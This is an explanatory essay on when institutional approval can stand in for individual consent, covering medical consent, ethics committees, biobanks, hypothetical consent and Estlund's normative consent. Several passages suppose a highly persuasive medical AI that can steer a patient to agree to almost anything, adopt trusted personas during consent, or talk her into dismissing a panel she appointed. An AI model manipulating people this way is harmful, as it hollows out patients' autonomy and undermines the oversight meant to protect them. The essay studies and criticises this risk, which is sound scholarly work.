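# Replacing individual consent with institutional authorization

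## When a person's agreement stops counting as consent

Consent is agreement that makes an act permissible when it would otherwise wrong the person agreeing. For example, a patient's consent permits a surgeon to cut them. Sometimes the people an act affects cannot agree to it, or their agreement is not valid consent. A society may then use institutional authorization, in which a committee, regulator, court or public vote decides that the act may go ahead without each person's valid consent. Ethics committees do this for some medical studies, and regulators do it when they license a factory whose smoke drifts over a town. Philosophers disagree about what such a decision can permit. Artificial intelligence has sharpened the disagreement because a system that argues well enough might persuade individuals, and perhaps the institution too, to agree to almost anything.

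In January 2026 Utah let an AI chatbot, Doctronic, begin renewing prescriptions online. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that state officials had set aside the laws that reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. Human doctors checked every refill in the first phase, but the company expected to move soon to full automation. In March, 11 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for a halt, but Utah expanded the programme. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that by October the state had approved three more pilots that could end with AI providing care plans and medications without human review.

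Suppose a much more capable system of this kind looks after a 70-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat. It proposes a blood thinner and tells her accurately how much the drug would lower her chance of a stroke and raise her chance of a serious bleed. It answers her questions and hides nothing, and she agrees. But the system also has her records and years of her messages, and it can predict how she will respond to almost any way of presenting the choice. It could have recommended against the drug just as truthfully, and she would have agreed to that. She would also have agreed to a stronger drug or to joining a clinical trial.

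The patient may well be better off on the blood thinner. But she would have agreed to any proposal, so her agreement is no evidence that the drug suits her. Whether it still counts as consent depends on what consent is for.

### Consent as a waiver

In moral philosophy, a claim is a right that one person holds against another, who then has a matching duty. A patient has a claim against everyone, including doctors and machines, that they not put drugs into her body, and she waives that claim when she consents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, one party consents to another party's doing something to them under a certain description, so agreeing to a blood thinner does not permit some other drug. In medicine the patient can also take the waiver back, which the seller of a car cannot do.

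Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, likewise describes consent as forgoing any moral objection to an act, and gives the difference between borrowing and stealing as an example. Philosophers sometimes call this the "moral magic" of consent, because a few words can make a wrongful act permissible. This effect does not depend on whether the act is good for the person. A Jehovah's Witness of sound mind who refuses a blood transfusion keeps their claim against being given one, even if it would save their life.

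A misunderstanding can invalidate a patient's agreement but leave a refusal binding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a competent patient who refuses a safe, urgent operation because of a simple misunderstanding, when there is no time to correct it. His refusal is as ill-informed as any invalid consent, yet medical practice forbids restraining him to operate. Some philosophers would allow force in such cases because they consider the patient's wish irrational. In the blood thinner case, if the patient's agreement turns out to be defective, her claim against being given the drug remains, and the system still may not give it to her.

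### What makes a yes valid

Bioethicists usually hold that valid consent requires competence, information, understanding and voluntariness. Competence is the ability to make the decision, and the level required varies with the intervention. The law has three standards for what doctors must disclose: what their profession customarily discloses, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what the particular patient would want to know given her own, perhaps unusual, values. A system that has read years of a patient's messages could meet even the third standard, possibly better than any doctor.

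Many people who join drug trials do not understand, even after being told, that they may get a placebo or that the trial exists to produce knowledge rather than to treat them. Researchers call this the therapeutic misconception. Philosophers disagree about whether these people have consented. If consent is an autonomous authorization, they have not. Others, including Gopal Sreenivasan, Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich, require less, and hold that it can be enough for the investigator to have given people a proper chance to understand, or to have avoided fraud.

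If the patient's consent in the blood thinner case is invalid, it should be because it wasn't voluntary. The usual threats to voluntariness are coercion (a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless she agrees), an inducement attractive enough to cloud her judgement, and the lack of any decent alternative. None of these applies, because nobody threatened the patient or offered her money, and she could have gone without the drug.

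*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy, and so undermines a person's ability to deliberate and authorize. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts it with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments and leaves people with beliefs they authentically endorse. A system that makes only true statements can still steer a patient's decision, even though it seems not to manipulate her under either definition. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of medical uses, warns that an accurate but unbalanced answer can compromise a patient's autonomy. Requiring balance only partly solves this problem, because there are many balanced ways to explain a blood thinner, and the system can choose the one that will persuade the patient.

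Two of Singh's criteria for consent concern the party who asks, which must not mislead the person or have subjugated her. The system did not mislead her. Whether it subjugated her is less clear, because it could have gotten any answer from her but may not have used that ability. A friend who could talk someone into anything does no wrong by honestly recommending a dentist, so the ability alone can hardly void every agreement. But under the ideal of non-domination, it is objectionable for a person to be under another's arbitrary control at all, however kind the controller.

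Ramana Kumar's *Consent across power differentials* (2024), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, shows how the problem can arise even when nobody means harm. Kumar imagines a babysitter who knows from experience what the child will notice, feel and ask for in different settings. The babysitter wants to respect the child's wishes, but those wishes depend on how the babysitter arranges the evening. The stronger party can produce, possibly by accident, any sign that it has respected the weaker party's wishes. The patient's agreement may therefore be valid, but neither she nor anyone watching could tell it apart from agreement that is not.

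### What information and time can repair

Consent can fail for different reasons, some of them practical. An unconscious patient lacks the capacity to agree. If she will wake and the treatment can wait, doctors can ask her later; if not, they rely on an advance directive or a proxy who decides for her. Other people are competent but out of reach. For example, a hospital cannot readily trace everyone behind a set of anonymized records from decades ago. Extra time may help with that, but it doesn't help when the people affected are not yet born.

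Better information is the best remedy when people don't understand what they are agreeing to. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between 2020 and 2025. In the randomized trials, patients with AI assistance understood the risks of a procedure significantly better than patients whose physician led the conversation. In counselling before a vasectomy, providers rated patients' understanding at 8.8 with AI help and 6.7 without, and the average consultation fell from 10.6 minutes to 7.7. There were few trials, and none could hide from patients whether they were dealing with an AI. The models tended to write above the recommended eighth-grade level, though in one study ChatGPT lowered its text from a twelfth-grade level to between seventh and eighth grade when asked.

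A few experiences change a person's values so deeply that she cannot know beforehand what they will be like, however well someone explains them. Some philosophers hold that she can still consent, as long as she knows how little she understands and wants to go ahead anyway.

Manipulation and domination are worse, because the usual remedy comes from the party causing the problem. Surgeons already delegate parts of the consent conversation to junior doctors, and *Is Consent-GPT valid?* examines what the public thinks of delegating them to a language model. A model that is good at explaining is also good at persuading, since both use the same skill. *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* notes that a model advising patients may reason with them in a balanced way or exploit their cognitive biases, and that its designers may not know which it will do. Getting more information from a manipulative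 model, or spending more time with it, gives it more opportunity to influence the patient. Time away from the model, a different adviser and the freedom to change one's mind would probably help more, provided the system has not also shaped that adviser's view.

*AI's Ability to Manipulate Decision Making Requires a Moratorium on Its Use* (Bard, 2023) argues that persuasive AI should be banned altogether from the consent process in medical research. American research rules require an ethics board to approve in advance all the material that investigators show to potential participants. If an AI adapts what it says to each person, the board has no fixed text to review. The AI might speak as a prominent scientist to one candidate and as a film star to another, or take on the look and voice of someone the candidate trusts. Bard's argument is strong against such disguises, which no human investigator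 could use either, but weaker against a system that only explains well, because a ban would also lose the gains in understanding that Dababneh and colleagues found.

Consent can also fail when every individual is competent, well informed and free. Suppose the clinic's system changes how it ranks patients for scarce appointments. The change affects all of them at once, and some will object for good reasons, so consent won't be unanimous. People who understand each other completely can still disagree, and explaining the change better may only make the objectors surer.

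### The dilemma

With these pieces in place, the problem that a very persuasive system raises can be set out step by step.

1. Giving the patient the drug would wrong her unless something licenses it.
2. Nothing but her own valid consent can license it.
3. The system could have obtained her agreement to almost anything.
4. Agreement obtained by a party with that ability is either valid or invalid.
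5. If it is invalid, the system may not give her the drug. Nor may it do anything else that needs her consent, to her or to anyone it could persuade as easily. This is paralysis.
6. If it is valid, the system may do to her almost anything it cares to propose. The requirement of consent rules out next to nothing, and protects nobody. This is hollowness.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject one of the first four steps. It is hard to reject the first without giving up the claim over one's own body. The third is a factual claim, and the measured persuasive power of present systems falls well short of what it describes, which postpones the problem for as long as that gap remains.

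Step 4 looks too crude because voluntariness comes in degrees, and a trivial act requires less of it than a dangerous one. A graded standard does reduce the paralysis, since the system could remind the patient to take her pills even if it could not enroll her in a drug trial. But the same choice remains for serious acts. Another reply is that a well-meaning system would use only as much persuasion as a good doctor would. Perhaps it would, but then the system's restraint would protect the patient, and her consent would add little.

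Defenders of institutional authorization reject step 2. They hold that a suitable body can sometimes license an act that the individual's agreement cannot, and ordinary practice lends this view some support. Doctors treat unconscious strangers in emergencies, and governments change traffic rules without asking each citizen, even though the changes alter everyone's chance of dying on the road. But these are the easier cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds that even critics of informed consent leave a core of it intact. When a patient of sound mind refuses a risky or invasive intervention, most people think only the most dire consequences of respecting her refusal could justify forcing it on her. A body that claims to authorize acts near that core needs a stronger argument than the example of traffic rules.

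### Hansson's society of vetoes

The paralysis half of the dilemma predates persuasive machines. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, reached it by asking when one person may expose another to danger. Contract theories, which ground moral rules in agreement among everyone the rules bind, seem to imply that a risk is acceptable if everyone who bears it consents. Taken literally, that gives each resident of a town a veto over anyone who wants to drive there. The drivers can veto the resident's coal fire, since its smoke slightly raises their risk of illness. Everyone can block everyone else, and the result is "a society of stalemates". *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, adds the case of a socially necessary factory that a few neighbours could block, to everyone's detriment.

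Hansson uses a problem from Robert Nozick, the philosopher of individual rights, to argue that a theory of rights cannot simply exempt tiny risks from consent. If stealing a penny violates a person's rights, there is no principled probability below which imposing a risk of death does not. A limit of one in a million may be sensible, but someone has to set it on grounds outside the theory. Paying objectors to give way works little better, because each has reason to hold out for more and nobody has a complete list of the people who breathe the smoke. Hansson also rejects an appeal to what people would agree to in some ideal situation, because they would bring different rules for handling risk to it.

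The problem in Hansson's town is too many valid refusals, whereas the patient on the blood thinner faces a system that no refusal would stop. Hollow consent doesn't arise in the older problem because no driver can persuade a whole town. Both problems create pressure to let some body decide for everyone, and that body then needs a rule. *Risk Ethics* describes two. The individualist principle accepts a risk to a person only if a benefit to that same person outweighs it, which lets minorities block progress much as the veto does. The collectivist principle counts benefits to anyone.

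Hansson uses a gas leak in a chemical factory to show the drawback of counting that way. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who then has a 90 per cent chance of dying, or vent the gas and expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a one in a thousand risk of death. Whether or not the repairman has volunteered, sending him in gives 0.9 expected deaths and venting the gas gives 10, so by this count the manager should send him in. Hansson holds that a rational decision-maker may refuse to do so, to avoid treating one person unfairly.

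## What an institution's approval does in place of consent

A hospital's research ethics committee replaces patients' consent with its own decision when it lets researchers read old medical records without asking the patients, but not when it corrects a misleading consent form or turns down a trial as too dangerous.

### Checking, vetoing, speaking for and licensing

A committee that checks consent looks at what investigators tell participants, how much they pay them and whether anyone is under pressure. The participant's consent still makes the study permissible, and the committee only vouches for the quality of that consent. Ross and Athanassoulis, in *The Role of Research Ethics Committees in Making Decisions About Risk*, describe a liberal view that committees should do only this, because competent adults know best which risks fit their own values.

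A committee can also block a study that people would gladly join, so the study needs both the committee's approval and the participants' consent. Paternalists favour this because most people handle probabilities badly and because illness can make a risky trial look better than it is. Eccles, Weijer and Mittman (2011) give another reason in *Requirements for ethics committee review for studies submitted to Implementation Science*. Research puts people at risk largely for the benefit of others, and the researchers may not be in a good position to judge whether that is acceptable. Ross and Athanassoulis themselves would leave the decision with participants, since the risks a person chooses to take express her idea of a good life.

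When a patient cannot decide, a proxy may decide for her. The proxy's role is to act on what she valued and what is good for her. A proxy who enrolled her in an experiment because the hospital was short of volunteers would be failing in that role.

When an institution authorizes an act without consent, it does not certify that the people affected agree or consent on their behalf, and sometimes it overrules people who have refused. Eccles and colleagues point out that ethics review and informed consent are separate requirements, so a committee can review a study and also allow the researchers to proceed without asking for consent.

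A committee's success at blocking reckless trials is no evidence that it may expose people to risks they reject. Blocking a trial keeps people away from risks they might have accepted, which is a separate power, but a committee that does this well is easily credited with the other power too.

### What happens to the person's claim

There are three accounts of what happens to the patient's claim against being given the blood thinner if an institution authorizes it without her consent.

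An institution might waive a person's right not to be given a drug, as she could have done herself. Whoever gives her the drug then does her no wrong and owes her nothing afterwards. But the institution needs the power to waive her right. She can grant it that power, as people do with a power of attorney. If she has not, it is unclear how the institution would have acquired it.

Alternatively, a stronger reason might override the claim. Suppose a man takes his neighbour's car without asking, to drive an injured child to hospital. He does the right thing, but the car is still hers, so he owes her an explanation and the cost of repairing any damage.

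There may also have been no claim against the act. A householder has no claim against passers-by looking at her front garden, so a council that lets them look takes nothing from her. Institutions are useful when a claim's boundary is vague, because somebody has to settle, for example, how much noise neighbours must put up with at night.

The difference matters when the institution makes a mistake. A patient's valid consent can make even an unwise operation permissible, and an institution with a real power to waive her claim could do the same through an unwise decision. But if the institution approves an act because it mistakenly believes that the reason for it is strong enough, or that no claim applies, anyone who acts on the approval still wrongs her. When approval rests on either ground, it is mainly evidence that the act was already permissible, and it cannot strengthen a weak reason.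 It is still valuable because it leaves the judgement to someone other than the party who wants to act.

### An unconscious patient, a stored record and a refusal

A woman arrives at hospital unconscious and bleeding internally. If she has appointed a proxy, the proxy can waive her claim against being cut. Most emergency patients have appointed nobody, and surgeons operate anyway. The more plausible view is that her claim never covered urgent surgery that she had no chance to accept or refuse. If the surgeon were instead overriding her claim, it would follow, oddly, that he owed her amends for saving her life.

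Whether that is right depends on what rights protect. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne contrasts two accounts. If rights protect choices, the surgeon infringes the patient's rights by operating without her consent, but if they protect interests, the surgeon does not, because the operation is good for her. Vallentyne defends a hybrid account, in which a person's actual consent or dissent, what she would have consented to, and the effect on her interests all matter. This kind of view can explain why a card in her purse refusing blood transfusions changes the case, even though it doesn't change her medical interests.

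Medical records are harder to classify. American law comes close to denying that patients have any claim over their records once their names are removed. Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove (2025), in *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*, explain that it lets researchers remove identifying details from records and tissue samples and then use them without notice, consent or outside oversight. But people can care where their records go even when nobody can tell whose they are. In April 2026, deidentified data from UK Biobank, a large British research collection, reportedly appeared on overseas commercial platforms. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, objects to the unauthorized movement of the data out of approved research, not to data sharing or commercial involvement as such. If the participants have a legitimate complaint about this,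 they still had some claim over their data after their names were removed.

When a record does identify the patient, a committee that opens it to researchers is better described as overriding her claim than as waiving it, because she never gave the committee the power to waive it. Even if the intrusion is small and the research valuable, the researchers still owe her secure storage, and arguably notice and a chance to opt out.

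Researchers have argued over this boundary in a trial design called "trials within cohorts". Patients agree to let researchers collect data from their health records. The researchers later pick some of them at random, offer those patients a new treatment, and compare them with the rest, who receive their usual care and are not told about the trial. Some defenders of the design hold that the unselected patients need not consent, just as people whom a telephone pollster doesn't call need not consent to the poll. Weijer, Goldstein and Taljaard (2017), in *TwiC or treat?*, reply that the trial uses the unselected patients' health data, while nobody studies the people a pollster doesn't call. They add that a committee could not properly waive consent here, because the researchers could have asked everyone at the outset to consent to being included in future trials.

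Suppose the patient with the irregular heartbeat accepts everything the system tells her about strokes and bleeding but still refuses the blood thinner, and a committee then approves the drug. The committee cannot waive her claim, because the claim is hers and she has declined to waive it. It also cannot say that no claim applies, because giving a competent person a drug she doesn't want is about as clear a case as there is. It could only override her claim, and her own benefit is not normally a strong enough reason to do that. A serious danger to others might be, as when a health authority isolates someone with a dangerous infection, but even then the authority should explain its decision and compensate the person for lost wages.

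A person's refusal still binds even if the system could have led her to refuse as easily as to agree, just as it would if she had misunderstood the facts.

### Following the rules and having permission

An approval can satisfy every legal rule and still leave open whether the act wrongs someone. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, trace part of the confusion to two meanings of "informed consent". The first is autonomous authorization, which a patient gives when she intentionally authorizes a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free from control by others. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal does not authorize it, and patients often submit to doctors' proposals in much the same way. The second meaning is effective consent, which is whatever satisfies the rules of the hospital or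 the legal system.

Autonomous authorization and legally valid consent can each occur without the other. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, a nineteen-year-old who decides after careful discussion to give a kidney to her injured twin. Her state sets the age of consent to surgery at twenty-one, and her parents, who were in Nepal when she donated, sue the hospital. Carol's authorization was autonomous but had no legal effect. The reverse could happen under a North Carolina statute. It treated a signed form as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient did not. A patient whose doctor had told her nothing could also count as consenting, provided that a reasonable person would have agreed if informed.

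The patient's agreement to the blood thinner would satisfy any ordinary consent rules, because a consent form doesn't record whether the system controlled her answer. Faden and Beauchamp would judge rules partly by how many genuine authorizations they reject and how many defective ones they accept. By that measure, consent rules could get worse as systems become more persuasive, even if nobody changes or breaks the rules.

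Faden and Beauchamp accept that good rules may depart far from autonomous authorization, since strict rules can slow research and burden patients. But they put the burden of moral proof on whoever defends the departure. Weijer and colleagues apply this to a revised form of trials within cohorts, in which patients agree at the start to take part in unspecified future trials. Although each patient has consented to every procedure, Weijer and colleagues hold that those in the comparison group have not authorized the trial, because people cannot adopt aims that have not been disclosed to them. An ethics committee therefore has to approve going ahead without that authorization, and the researchers have to justify doing so by the value of the study, its low risk and the impossibility of doing it any other way.

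*The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) rejects autonomous authorization as a demanding test of valid consent in clinical research and proposes a fair transaction between the parties as the test instead. More agreements would count as valid under this standard, so committees would have fewer gaps in consent to fill.

### Best interests and imbalances of power

In England and Wales, the Court of Protection makes decisions for adults who lack the mental capacity to make them. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires the judge to decide in the person's best interests and to consider her wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. The court can do for her only what she could have done for herself if she had capacity. Faden and Beauchamp ground such arrangements in beneficence, or concern for the person's good, because there is no autonomous choice to respect. Considering her values restores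 some of what she would have contributed to the decision.

Who counts as unable to consent therefore matters a great deal. After the *Cheshire West* ruling of 2014, British courts generally treated adults who lacked the legal capacity to decide about their care as unable to consent to confinement. If such a person lived under continuous supervision and was not free to leave, legal safeguards applied. The UK Supreme Court overruled that decision in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026). It held that an adult who is aware enough of her living arrangements to know and communicate whether she is happy with them can give "valid consent" to confinement by expressing her wishes and feelings. Nobody should infer that she has consented if there is serious doubt.

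According to Enfield Council's *Snapshot Guidance for Practitioners*, a person who consents in this way is not legally deprived of liberty, so the safeguards no longer apply. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports that three charities that intervened in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". The court reasonably pointed out that life at home with carers is very unlike life in a cell, and that the old test did not account for the difference. But this kind of consent is effective consent, which can fall well short of autonomous authorization. Carers also strongly influence whether a person seems content, just as Kumar's babysitter determines what the child asks for.

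European data law addresses situations in which people are able to decide but would find it hard to refuse. Under recital 43 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent should not be the legal ground for using someone's data where there is a clear imbalance between that person and the organization, particularly if the organization is a public authority. Recitals guide the interpretation of the regulation but are not binding, according to ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*. If a tax office asks a shopkeeper to agree to a check of her bank records, for example, she may well feel unable to refuse, so her agreement means little. The office needs another legal ground, such as a task in the public interest with a basis in law, and legislators should specify the purpose.

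The law discounts the shopkeeper's agreement because she was in no position to withhold it, and relies on another justification instead. Nobody speaks for her or asks what she would have wanted. The office can still act, but it cannot use her agreement as its justification. Her refusal also carries less weight, since an office that does not need her consent can often proceed without it, though the GDPR gives people other protections, including rights to object.

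Recital 43 is not limited to public authorities, so it might in principle extend to a system that can out-argue anyone it deals with. However, it covers only data, and a statute can justify reading someone's bank records much more easily than giving them a drug. Even for data, researchers must show a valid legal basis for their research, although the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026), an EU body that guides the application of the GDPR, presumes in draft guidelines that research is compatible with the data's original purpose.

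### Biobanks and consent to governance

Biobanks store blood, tissue and health data for studies that nobody has planned yet, so they cannot tell donors which studies they are agreeing to. Most ask for broad consent instead. *Broad consent under the GDPR* describes a single encounter in which the donor permits the collection and storage of samples and data, and their future use in unspecified research. A committee then approves the later studies one by one. O'Doherty and colleagues (2011), in *From consent to institutions*, set out what such a system would need if donors are to accept less specific consent in exchange for better governance. It should treat participants and the public as a collective body, be trustworthy, adapt over time and suit the particular biobank. They drew up a model based on these principles for the BC Generations Project in British Columbia.

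Burke, Beskow and colleagues (2018) write in *Informed Consent in Translational Genomics* that a donor agrees to let other people make decisions on her behalf. She therefore most needs to know who will decide, how, and on what principles. At dbGaP, an American repository of genetic data, committees of federal employees check that each request respects the restrictions on the data and comes from a qualified researcher, but not whether donors would approve. Burke and colleagues mention studies linking genes to political ideology, antisocial behaviour and educational attainment as research that donors might find objectionable. American rules on broad consent require biobanks to warn donors that they might have refused some of the studies if asked.

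An institution can waive a person's claim if she has given it the power to do so. Faden and Beauchamp allow for such broad authorizations, even for a patient who authorizes her doctor to make every decision about her treatment. A biobank's committee can permit a study that the donor has never heard of, and its permission holds even if she would have chosen differently, as long as the study falls within the limits she agreed to. She has given the committee no authority outside those limits.

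The committee's authority therefore depends on the first consent being valid. If a recruiter lied about who could use the samples, or the donor thought the blood was for her own diagnosis, she never gave the committee authority to decide for her, and it cannot make up for that by deciding carefully. Similarly, a solicitor who sells a house on a forged power of attorney has no right to sell it, even if he acts in good faith and gets an excellent price.

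Critics argue that broad consent fails this test because it is too unspecific to be informed. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* replies that donors need to deliberate about whether to enter the scheme and be governed by it, which they can do without details of every study. That seems right if the scheme has definite limits and donors know them, but it is less clear that donors do. *A Preliminary Study to Explore the Informed Consent Approach* found that people interviewed about Malaysian biobanks said they used broad consent but described something closer to blanket consent, which allows any research. If the people running a biobank are confused about this, its donors probably are too.

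Consent can also be valid when given but no longer suit the person's circumstances years later. Rothstein and colleagues describe a healthy 25-year-old who lets a biobank follow her health records indefinitely. Years later the records show mental illness or domestic violence, but she has forgotten that she signed and so doesn't know she can withdraw. UK Biobank's form covers access to records "even after my incapacity or death". Rothstein and colleagues propose that American researchers have access to future identifiable records for a limited period, such as five years, and then have to ask again. Under the European Health Data Space, a new EU system for sharing health records, a research permit lasts at most ten years and may be extended for ten more.

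Some scholars would put less weight on consent. Hoeyer calls it an inadequate solution to donors' concerns about biobanks and would rather work on making the institutions trustworthy. Much of that work remains, since a survey cited by Burke and colleagues found that 81 per cent of American biobanks had oversight bodies led by experts, but only 26 per cent had a community advisory board. Good governance protects donors whether or not their consent was sound, and in practice it may protect them more than any form they sign. But if the first consent was invalid, the biobank cannot claim to act on the donor's authority. It has to argue that the research overrides her claim, that she never had one, or perhaps that she would have agreed if asked properly.

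A very persuasive system makes the first consent more valuable to whoever obtains it, because one doubtful yes would make every later approval possible. The two-step model also offers some protection against such a system. A patient could choose a panel of people she trusts to decide about her treatment while she is well and before the system has any of her records. But medical consent is revocable, so the system could try to persuade her to dismiss the panel. She could make the arrangement difficult to cancel, but then it would also bind her if she changed her mind for good reasons of her own.

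## Whether people would have consented, or ought to have

A biobank that misled its donors might defend its research by saying that they would have agreed if asked properly, and a regulator might say much the same about a factory's neighbours. Both would be appealing to hypothetical consent, the agreement a person would have given under certain conditions. A bolder defence is that people ought to have agreed, so it doesn't matter whether they did. Either argument, if it worked, would give an institution's approval some of the moral force of consent.

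### Consent for a whole population

In *Risk and Consent*, MacLean (1982) considered decisions that a central body makes for everyone, such as a national limit on a pollutant. He held that anyone who imposes risks this way must justify doing so, and that consent was the most promising justification. He doubted that appeals to justice, rights or efficiency would settle how safe is safe enough.

No government can obtain the actual consent of millions of people, so MacLean turned to other kinds of consent and to what a reasonable person would agree to. He described three models of consent, each more able to justify central decisions than the one before, but also more controversial. In *Consent and the Justification of Risk Analysis* (1986), he applied this problem to regulatory agencies. Legislatures created most of these agencies but did not authorize them to do whatever they please, so an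 agency still has to explain how its decisions rest on the consent of the governed.

Theories of political authority show why the kinds of consent that cover more people tend to be more controversial. Few people have expressly agreed to obey their government. Some philosophers count living in a country or voting there as tacit consent, which covers far more people, but Frank argues in *Against Normative Consent* that such behaviour falls well short of agreeing. David Hume gave the example of a man who is kidnapped and carried aboard a ship while he sleeps. He doesn't accept the captain's authority just because he doesn't jump into the sea. A resident of Hansson's town who breathes her neighbours' coal smoke because she can't afford to move is in a similar position. Hypothetical consent covers even more people, since it can include those who have said no.

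### What people would have agreed to

John Rawls argued that principles of justice are fair if people would choose them without knowing their own place in society. In the best-known objection, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) explains why the objection also seems to apply to consent. Consenting is the use of a power, and a power has no effect until someone uses it, so consent that a person would have given but didn't has no effect.

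Enoch sets out a second objection with the case of an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion to live. She would have consented if she had been awake, perhaps because she fears death or wants to see her children again. If the transfusion is permissible because she would have consented, and she would have consented for those reasons, then it is permissible because of those reasons. They seem enough to justify it on their own, so her hypothetical consent seems to add nothing.

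Enoch answers this objection with an analogy from science. A substance's solubility in water can explain something in biology, whichever of several physical structures makes it soluble. Similarly, the doctor doesn't have to know why the patient would have agreed to the transfusion. The patient's reason might have been joy in life, duty to her family or a wish to finish a philosophy paper, and in each case the transfusion would be permissible because she would have agreed.

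This answer works better for some hypothetical conditions than for others. Suppose a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and a bystander who doesn't speak his language holds him back. The bystander can say that the man would have stopped if he had known about the bridge, whatever his reasons. It is harder to say that a citizen would have accepted the state's authority if he had been rational, because what a rational person would accept may just be what there is good reason to accept. A regulator has the same difficulty when it says that reasonable people would accept a one-in-a-million risk of death. It is defending the limit on its merits, and mentioning consent adds little.

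Dworkin's objection needs a different answer, which depends on why actual consent matters. Enoch compares two more unconscious patients, who would both have refused the transfusion if awake. One is a Christian Scientist who rejects transfusions on religious grounds, and the other is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks doctors may give blood to the patient who fears needles. He is unsure about the Christian Scientist but sure that her case is harder, even if the transfusion would do both patients equal good. She identifies with her faith and wants it to guide what she does, so giving her blood would violate a commitment central to who she is. The other patient may see his fear as something to overcome.

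Enoch calls the concern in her case nonalienation, meaning that people should be able to live by their own deepest commitments. He distinguishes it from sovereignty, which is having the last word on certain matters. Suppose his daughter, worried about his health, refuses to pass him the salt. Salt isn't central to his life, but if he insists, she should pass it because it is his dinner. She can't justify refusing by saying that he would agree with her under better conditions. Hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the concern for nonalienation, but not the concern for sovereignty, which depends on what a person actually decides.

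An unconscious patient has made no decision for her doctors to respect, so they can be guided by her commitments. Something similar may hold for people who have decades-old records and can no longer be traced. It doesn't hold for neighbours who have read the factory's plans and object. Enoch considers hypothetical-consent accounts of political authority "hopeless", because a dictatorship that governed in line with everyone's deepest commitments would still be a dictatorship.

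That conclusion is convincing when the decision belongs to one person, such as whether to take a drug or what to eat for dinner. It is less clear for the air over a town, which no resident can claim to control alone. Somebody has to decide who may burn coal there, and the question is what gives them that authority.

### What people ought to have agreed to

The political philosopher David Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require action. Within limits, a person has to do what someone with authority tells them to do, because that person said so. Consent theorists hold that nobody has authority over a person who hasn't agreed to it. In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, Estlund (2005) points out that they treat agreement at gunpoint as null, meaning that it has no moral effect, but think a refusal always blocks authority, however bad the reasons for it. He asks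 why a refusal can't be null too.

Estlund's main example is a plane crash. A flight attendant trying to help the injured tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says, and Joe wrongly refuses. According to consent theory, Joe's wrongful refusal frees him from her authority. Estlund finds this implausible, and thinks Joe has to obey her even when she makes modest mistakes. If she sends him for bandages when it would be wiser to secure drinking water first, he should still fetch the bandages.

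Estlund calls his alternative normative consent. Estlund (2011), in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, gives the argument in nine steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. If a person's refusal is null, she is under whatever authority she would have been under if she had consented.
2. Consenting to an authority establishes it.
3. So a person whose refusal is null is under the authority.
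4. A refusal to accept an authority is null if it is wrong.
5. So a person who wrongly refuses is under the authority anyway.
6. A person who never had the chance to refuse is free of the authority only if a refusal would have blocked it.
7. So she is not free of it if refusing would have been wrong.
8. It would be wrong to refuse the authority of a democracy that makes good enough decisions and meets certain other conditions.
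9. So the people who live in such a democracy are under its authority, whether or not they have consented.

Step 6 deals with the objection that most people never had the opportunity to refuse and so can't have refused wrongly. Estlund replies that they missed nothing important, because if a woman would have been under the authority whatever she answered, asking her would have given her only a trivial choice. But if asked, she might have given a good reason for refusing that nobody had thought of, and an institution that never asks is less likely to find out that a refusal would have been permissible.

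Estlund doesn't think that every wrongful refusal is null. A man who has borrowed his friend's car several times may be wrong to refuse when the friend asks for his, but the friend still isn't allowed to take it. A refusal of sex forbids it, even if the refusal is somehow wrong. But if someone objects every time her flatmate wants to play the stereo, her objections eventually lose their force. Estlund admits that he has no rule for sorting these cases, but he tentatively suggests that it matters whether ignoring the refusal would let someone interfere with another person's body or property. Authority only puts people under a duty to obey, and in his later reply he writes that "normative consent permits nothing".

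This limit matters because institutions usually want permission to do something to people. Even if Estlund is right, a health authority could at most give a patient a duty to take a tablet, but couldn't entitle a nurse to put it in the patient's mouth. A regulator might have the authority to make residents follow safety instructions, but it would need a separate argument to permit smoke that enters their lungs. Smoke is a little like the sound of a stereo and a little like an unwanted touch, and Estlund's tentative distinction doesn't settle which comparison is right.

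Some bioethicists have considered using normative consent to grant permissions. Manson discusses a proposal to apply it to taking organs after death. He notes that the proposal departs radically from opt-out schemes because it rejects the assumption that using the organs without consent is prohibited.

### Whether there is a duty to consent, and what it adds

Step 8 depends on a duty to consent, and the philosopher Henry Richardson doubts that Estlund has shown there is one. Estlund argues that by promising to obey the law, people assure one another that the legal system will work. Richardson objects that people in an established democracy may already trust each other enough. In reply, Estlund points to people who break the law because they don't think it binds them. American tax authorities estimated that domestic evasion cost $353 billion in 2001. But Estlund can only guess how much of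 this would stop if people believed they had a duty to obey, and he calls his conclusion partly a conjecture.

Each institution would need its own version of this argument. Even if people have a duty to accept the authority of a whole legal system, it may not be wrong to refuse the authority of a committee that enrols patients in a trial without asking them.

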